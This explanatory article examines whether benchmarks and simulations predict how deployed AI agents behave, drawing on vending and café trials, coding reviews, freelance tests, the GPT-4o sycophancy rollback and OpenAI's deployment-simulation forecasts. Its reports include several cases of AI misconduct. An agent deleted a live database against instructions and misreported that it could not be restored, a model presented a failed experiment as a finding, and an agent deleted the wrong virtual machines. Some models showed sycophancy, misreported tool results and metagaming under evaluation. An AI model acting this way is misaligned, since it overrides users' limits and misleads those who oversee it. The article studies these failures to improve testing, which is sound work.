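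The simulated profits therefore wrongly suggested that the shop would make money, although the comparison isn't exact because the shop used a later model than the one that scored $2,218. The simulation better predicted the kind of trouble the shop would have. In both the simulated email to the FBI and the shop's promise of a delivery in a blazer, the agent had a basic fact wrong and kept acting on it. Anyone who had read the logs of the worst runs, and not only the average scores, would have been less surprised.

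### Newer models, better tools or tired customers?

After this first phase, Anthropic predicted that better tools, stronger instructions and smarter models would fix many of the failures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that the company then tried all three. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and inventory records that always showed what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it follow a procedure for new requests, researching the price and delivery time before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective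 changes.

To separate the effect of the models from that of the tools and procedures, Anthropic would have needed to run the shop with each model using both the old and the new tools. It reports results only for the old model with the old tools and the new model with the new tools, and it kept changing the setup along the way. The improvement is real, but the results don't show how much of it a buyer would get by upgrading the model alone.

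Some of the individual changes can still be judged. Showing the agent what it had paid for an item directly addressed sales below cost, and a smarter model would also have needed a way to look up that number. Adding a second agent as chief executive seems to have helped little. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it was added, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic notes that it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

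Anthropic says it also helped that employees, who were the shop's customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals. A shop will make more money when its customers stop haggling, even if its manager hasn't improved, and a new shop elsewhere would face customers who hadn't yet tired of it.

The agents still made mistakes after the upgrades. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a vote had gone a particular way, and it announced that a member of staff was now the company's real chief executive. People still had to stock the shelves,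 check purchases and get the agents out of such situations, so the improved results came from a business with considerable human help.

### How much did the customers matter?

Petersson told PYMNTS that the biggest reason for the gap between the simulation and the shop was that human customers could interact with the agent. This fits the evidence fairly well, since most of the discounts, giveaways and cubes sold at a loss began with a conversation. The customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed trying to make the agent misbehave. The simulated customers were too easy to deal with, as simulated patients had been in tests of medical chatbots.

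Petersson's explanation doesn't cover everything. The customer who offered $100 for the soft drink was trying to give the shop money, and the invented payment account had nothing to do with haggling. Anthropic could have tested the explanation by running the shop for a month with the messaging channel closed and seeing whether the losses stopped.

The explanation also implies that results will depend on who the customers are. Most offices have fewer people than Anthropic's who know how to manipulate a language model, so an ordinary workplace might have seen smaller losses. A public website might see larger ones, because strangers can try the same tricks thousands of times and have no reason to stop when the tricks are no longer fun. Anthropic saw some evidence of this when it let reporters at the Wall Street Journal use the agent, and they also found ways to get products for free.

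*AutoVend* (2026) surveys later benchmarks that simulate online stores, a supermarket and a cross-border shop. Some now record which actions gained or lost money, because it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded. That should make a simulation more useful for finding faults, but someone still has to imagine the customers.

### A café, a shop and a radio station

Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. Petersson (2026), in a conference talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, said the machines had done poorly at first, become workable about six months later, and eventually seemed too easy to run. The company moved on to a café in Stockholm, a shop in San Francisco and several radio stations. The agents running the café and the shop advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired people.

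Both businesses were doing poorly. The café lost 6,000 (Petersson gave no currency) over a few months under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which at one point agreed to a 99% discount. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and results appeared to improve. But Gemini had run the café during the unusual demand that followed publicity about the opening, so the two models faced different conditions. The profit figures also leave out fixed costs.

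GPT-5.5 was much harder to talk into a bad deal. It also refused free food to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, a trade Petersson thought might have been worthwhile. When the team asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that they were the best ones because there were no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time.

Simulation remains useful for comparing models because it can keep the tools and customers the same. On Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 unexpectedly earned much less than the older Opus 4.7. Petersson attributes this to Anthropic having removed a part of training meant to teach business skills, but that explanation, though plausible, is untested.

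The simulation also has a weakness that grows as models become more capable, which is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's newer models, Fable, considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. The tester therefore can't be sure what the model would have done with a real customer's money.

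### Code that passes its tests

The gap between test and use is easier to measure for coding agents, because the people who would use the code can read it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests determine whether it works. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a broader standard.

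METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. Depending on the model, they rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI fixes that had passed the automated tests, according to LeadDev.

Maintainers also turn down good work, so for comparison METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Before the adjustment, the automatic score was on average 35 percentage points higher than the share of fixes that maintainers would accept. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24 points, and METR estimates that roughly half of the fixes that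 passed the tests would still not be merged.

Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the software, and some did not solve the problem, even though the tests had passed. A company that wants a quick internal tool may not care about conventions, so it might accept a larger share of the code.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models because the human authors could revise their fixes after reviewers' comments, while each model had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the objections. However, the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply new tests, which favoured the models.

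Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that a project's tests often check for one particular solution, so they can fail a correct fix that works differently. When METR showed the maintainers fixes that had failed the tests, it found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 16%, but it would have to be much higher to offset the bad fixes that tests pass.

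METR suggests that the gap makes the slowdown it had measured among experienced programmers slightly less surprising. The size of the gap is out of date because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a buyer can't subtract 24 points from a current model's score. But a buyer can copy the method cheaply by asking the engineers who will maintain the code to review 50 fixes without knowing who wrote them.

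### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) applies a similar standard to many kinds of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects from freelancers in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished product, which human evaluators compare with the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

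The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest scores, from July 2026: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best score grew sixfold in about nine months, so these figures are poor forecasts for models released since.

The top score of 15.8% was first reported as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. With about 38 successes in 240 projects, the 15.8% score has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus five points.

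As with Project Vend, both the models and the setup around them improved. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average price of $600 for the freelancers' projects. The actual cost was lower because many projects stayed under the limit, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to identify the one acceptable result in six.

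The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The center adjusted the judge until its results matched human ratings of earlier models, then used it to rate two new models.

| Models | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

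The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but it overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the problem. An automatic score that matched human judgement last year may therefore stop matching it when a better model arrives, and people relying on the score will see only an impressive improvement.

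### A new hire's work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

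Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. A reader who trusted the report would have learned something false, and correcting the error would have required checking how the experiment worked.

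OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and promised "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading on its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested it and five other models the same month, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

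This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because Epoch's standard may be higher than an industry's, and a handful of tasks at one research organisation can't represent professional work as a whole. But a manager who read the heading as permission to stop checking the output would probably be disappointed. Epoch's results also make AI look less useful than Epoch has found it in practice. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the job.

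### Replit and Klarna

Tests by Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety use real work but have no real consequences. Two products that companies released to customers show what can happen when there are consequences.

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from written instructions, and in 2025 it advertised itself as the safest place for this kind of programming, known as "vibe coding". That July Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent several days building an application with the agent and posted about his progress, enthusiastically at first. He then told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

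Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the development database from the one customers use, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing any code. These changes limit what the agent can do, so they work even if the model follows instructions no better than before.

Lemkin's good first week was a kind of pilot. By the rule of three, even 1,000 actions without a disaster would have been consistent with a disaster rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Without knowing the rate, an engineer could still have learned before the first day that a single mistake could destroy live data, by checking whether the agent had permission to delete it.

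Klarna, a Swedish payments company, by contrast used AI for a large volume of routine work. In February 2024 it published first-month results for a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to Klarna, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing as much work as 700 full-time human agents. The company also said customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

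These figures came from deployment rather than a demonstration, which makes them better evidence than most vendor claims, but Klarna chose and measured them itself. The comparison of 2 minutes with 11 may also be unfair if the assistant took the easier questions. Suppose human staff had needed 5 minutes for the easiest two-thirds of enquiries and 23 for the rest, an average of 11. If the assistant took the easiest two-thirds, it would have cut the time for those enquiries from 5 minutes to 2, which is still a large saving but much smaller than a cut from 11 to 2.

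In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, although many commentators treated the change as proof that the assistant had failed, and in November 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 agents. The original claim about volume held up, but the first month's averages did not predict how much the company would come to value human help for the customers the assistant served badly.

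### Why 95% per step doesn't mean 36% per task

People often explain such failures with a calculation. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a task has n steps that must all be right, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance of completing a 20-step task is about 36%. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks, the agent would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

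The calculation shows that a product described as "95% accurate" may be far from finished. It also helps explain why meeting 65% of the requirements falls so far short of acceptable work. If an agent had a 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time.

The formula is a poor forecast because it assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent. Petersson lists about 2,000 turns for a run of Vending-Bench 2. Even with 99.9% reliability per turn, the formula would give an agent only a 14% chance of getting through the simulated year without a fatal mistake. In practice, an agent can order too many crisps and still end the year with a profit.

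Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is then 0.05 × (1 − r), so the results change quickly as r rises. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks, which would change the results even if the agent repaired none of them.

| Assumption, with 95% of steps correct on average | Tasks of 20 steps completed |
|---|---|
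| Errors are independent and all are fatal | 36% |
| The agent repairs half of its errors | 60% |
| The agent repairs four-fifths of its errors | 82% |
| No repairs; half the tasks have 99% of steps correct, the other half 91% | 48% |
| No repairs; all errors fall in the same 5% of tasks | 95% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right could complete anywhere from none of its tasks to 95% of them if no errors are repaired. It would complete none if each task contained exactly one error.

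Clustered errors raise the share of completed tasks, but they make the remaining failures harder to prevent. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but a second checker that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. Project Vend's chief executive agent was a checker of this kind, since it ran on the same model as the agent it supervised.

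The formula can also be too optimistic. It treats the twentieth step as no harder than the first, but *Vending-Bench* found that agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. It also treats all steps as equally important, even though deleting a database that has no backup can end a project and twenty careless edits to a draft may take an hour to fix.

Length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for agents on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the work had taken a professional. Hours of human work are only a rough substitute for the number of steps an agent takes, and success did fall with length in some fields, such as coding. Still, a buyer will usually learn more by counting the tasks an agent completes in a trial than by multiplying its success rates on individual steps. The buyer should also record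 which errors the agent fixed without help.

### Why published failures give no failure rate

The deleted database and the invented blazer became well known because they were unusual or funny, while days when agents worked without incident usually went unreported. Without a count of all the days or users, these cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

The difficulty of the work also changes. Andon Labs gave its agents a café to run once vending machines had become too easy. Embarrassing stories therefore kept appearing, and someone who followed only those stories would not know that the agents had improved.

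Measuring how often an agent does something requires repeating the same situation. At one of Andon Labs' radio stations, Gemini agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. The company could not run hundreds of real stations to see how often this would happen, so it copied the station's history up to the request and had several models continue from there in simulation, 25 times each. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero plays in 25 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, and the result applies only to that request at that station.

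## Can a developer forecast how a new model will behave before releasing it?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please people at the expense of good advice "sycophancy". Unlike any buyer, OpenAI had trained the model, could test it without limit and knew how people had used earlier versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company still did not foresee the problem.

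### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions in subjects like mathematics and coding, and ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of ChatGPT users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people who get a new version with people who keep the old one. The update generally did well on the question sets, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed that impression against the good results and decided to launch. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems.

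The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training reward signals. If training pushes a model towards pleasing people, the model will tend to do well on a test of whether it pleases them. OpenAI also suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

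OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday users' reactions had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The full withdrawal began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

The expert testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often they had concerns about updates that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the testers had concerns about all five, their warning was weak evidence of a problem. Not testing for sycophancy was the clearer mistake, and OpenAI said it would add a test. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression.

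### Faults outside the model

A developer can also test a model correctly and then deliver something worse. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs in the systems that ran the models. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, adds Claude Opus 3 to the affected models.

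Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so different users had different symptoms, and their complaints did not point to a single cause. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets full marks on a test that scores only the final answer, even though a user would notice the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic also needed more unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

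Similar complaints arose in spring 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Evidence before release | What users experienced | Days until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default (4 March) | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits | An agent that seemed less intelligent | 34 |
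| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's inactivity (26 March) | Passed code reviews, automatic tests and staff use | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | 15 |
| An instruction to write more briefly (16 April) | Weeks of testing with no measured decline | Worse code | 4 |

The tests had measured the effect of reduced reasoning fairly well, but Anthropic wrongly assumed that users would accept the tradeoff. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Many staff were using a different build from the public one, and even when engineers tested the public build, an unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions.

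The harm from the instruction to be brief was small. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. A model that usually scores 80% on a 500-question test could easily gain or lose three points by chance, so a narrow set of tests was unlikely to detect the drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it is moving more of its staff to the public build.

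### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI and Anthropic had tested mostly on cases that someone had thought of in advance. A developer also has a record of what people really ask. Andon Labs had replayed such a record on a small scale with its radio station. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, does something similar with hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT conversations. The method has five steps:

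1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, and fix the instructions for an AI grader that labels each reply. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
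5. After release, use the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

A test score can serve as a forecast when the test prompts are a random sample of real messages. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of a set of difficult prompts. If one real message in 1,000 is like those prompts, the model will misbehave 10 times in every 100,000 replies. If only one in 10,000 is, it will misbehave once. The score is 10% in both cases, and the set of difficult prompts doesn't show how common such messages are in real use. A random sample contains them in roughly their true proportion.

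The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would react or how a long exchange might drift. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

OpenAI does not report trying the method on the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The 20 behaviours it tracked for the newer models include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, which are close to the problems with that update, but not sycophancy. The audit might have detected sycophancy, but many replies from a slightly too agreeable model look harmless when read one at a time.

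### How good the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They froze the main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real behaviour, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

OpenAI's usual test, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

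The two methods gave different results in five of those cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, which Challenging Prompts never drew out of any model. Challenging Prompts therefore predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Outside those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation still looks better, but much of its lead comes from detecting a behaviour that the older test could not measure.

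Comparing two simulations also removes some of the method's own bias. The simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulations underestimated both rates but correctly predicted an increase.

The sizes of the forecasts were harder to get right. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

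| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
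| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast. At the other extreme, the simulation predicted almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools, after that rate had more than tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5. The error is the larger of f ÷ r and r ÷ f, where f is the predicted rate and r is the real rate, so predicting half the real rate counts the same as predicting double. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

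The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast will get that broad pattern right. In the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that just assumes GPT-5.4 will behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

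The researchers had registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, and it did not. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count:

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample, and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours but a slightly higher average loss, and the difference was far from significant (p-value = 0.66).

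This rule gives most weight to common behaviours. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation lost more from predicting 127 false statements of fact instead of 322 than from its 21-fold error on calculator hacking. It would have won if false statements had been excluded, but lost by much more if misreported tools, where it did well, had been excluded instead. Because the result depends so heavily on two or three behaviours, the test can't show which method is better.

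The simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer can sort behaviours this way only after release. Before release, it has only the forecasts, which differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold for eight behaviours. Five of those eight moved in the predicted direction. The other three, harassment, false statements and calculator hacking, rose when the simulation had forecast a fall.

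### Were these forecasts made before release?

The researchers registered their main forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out. They had registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered a new set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit those results, but a company deciding in March whether to launch would have had only the first set.

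The old forecasts were closer than those from Challenging Prompts for seven of the nine behaviours that both methods covered, but the difference in average loss was not statistically significant. The April forecasts were closer for eight. The researchers then found that they had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and after the correction the simulation was closer for six. They warn against treating this result as confirmation, since they made the correction after seeing the outcome. They also disclose that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, which had favoured their method.

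OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-5.5, it estimated rates by having the model answer in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. In the next card, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it had since changed the simulation too much to check those estimates fairly. The changes may well have improved the method, but GPT-5.4 is still the only model in the series with scored forecasts that the researchers had fixed before seeing the results. OpenAI says checking its estimates will be a priority for future cards.

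### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because people hold different conversations with the new model than they did with the old one. It can also go wrong because the simulated model runs in different conditions from the real one, for example with a search tool that returns different pages. The researchers separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had gone on to have with GPT-5.4 itself. If A is the rate in the old conversations (the forecast), B is the rate in the new conversations and r is the real rate, then

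A ÷ r = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ r)

A ÷ B is the error from the shift in conversations, because A and B use the same model and simulated conditions. B ÷ r is the error from the environment, because B and r use the same model and kind of conversation under different conditions. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, where the total error was 21-fold, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the simulated model through different software than ChatGPT uses. They say they have since fixed this.

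This is encouraging for OpenAI, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. It also limits what the method can catch. Anthropic's 2025 faults were in the routing, the servers and a compiler. A simulation that bypassed those systems would have produced good replies, so the forecast would have missed the faults.

Recent conversations may be better material for a forecast than old ones. The researchers found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Users don't account for all of that variation, because OpenAI also changed the system prompt during that time.

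### Could the model tell that it was a test?

Evaluation awareness can make a forecast inaccurate if the model behaves better when it expects someone to check its work. To measure this awareness, the researchers collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real use, in simulated use and in traditional tests. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to read each complete transcript and judge whether it came from a test. Another monitor checked the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the work.

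| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 100% | 29% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |

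Traditional tests were easy to recognise, mostly from their format. An exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py was often enough to identify one. The detector mislabelled 5% of real conversations, and most of these seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. The detector identified nearly every mathematics problem as a test, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading while solving one, so this gives little reason to doubt those scores. The tests for scheming and reward hacking are more worrying, because metagaming was common in them and a monitor rated its average influence on the model's decisions at 51 and 73 out of 100, compared with less than 0.1 in real use.

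Averages across tests can mislead here too. In 27% of the transcripts from scheming tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, was being tested. Nearly all of these transcripts came from one of the 15 tests, which gives the model an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. Eight of the other tests produced none. A developer could therefore keep many of its existing tests and replace the few that prompt this reasoning.

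The simulated conversations had an advantage that a real forecast would lack, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue from replies that an older model wrote, and if it is capable enough, it might detect that they don't sound like its own.

### Agents and the tools they use

An agent is much harder to simulate than a chatbot, because it reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Those files and systems will have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict.

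OpenAI's researchers used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and network services that it could read but not change. A language model acting as judge then compared a real and a simulated version of the same task and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

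A simulation can look real and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the researchers also checked the rates. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates roughly matched those in real use, just about within the margins of error.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, the same method predicted a rise in what OpenAI calls severity 3 misbehaviour. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that some work might have been lost.

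The prediction therefore held, but it was not purely a forecast, because some of the simulated tasks came from employees who were already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card describes the absolute rate as low. The simulated tools were also less convincing this time. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated version as the real one 42% of the time, though this may be due more to a better judge than to a worse simulation.

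### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so a regulator or an independent researcher can't repeat any of this. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The researchers had five newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

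Rates predicted from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, compared with 0.91 for the forecasts from private data, though the two figures cover slightly different models and behaviours. About 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so if the prediction is 10 cases per 100,000, the real figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. In a related analysis of three of the models, predictions from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

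WildChat conversations predict a new model's behaviour better than one might expect, given that they are old and often short. About two-thirds of those sampled contain no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. Yet tests using these conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place.

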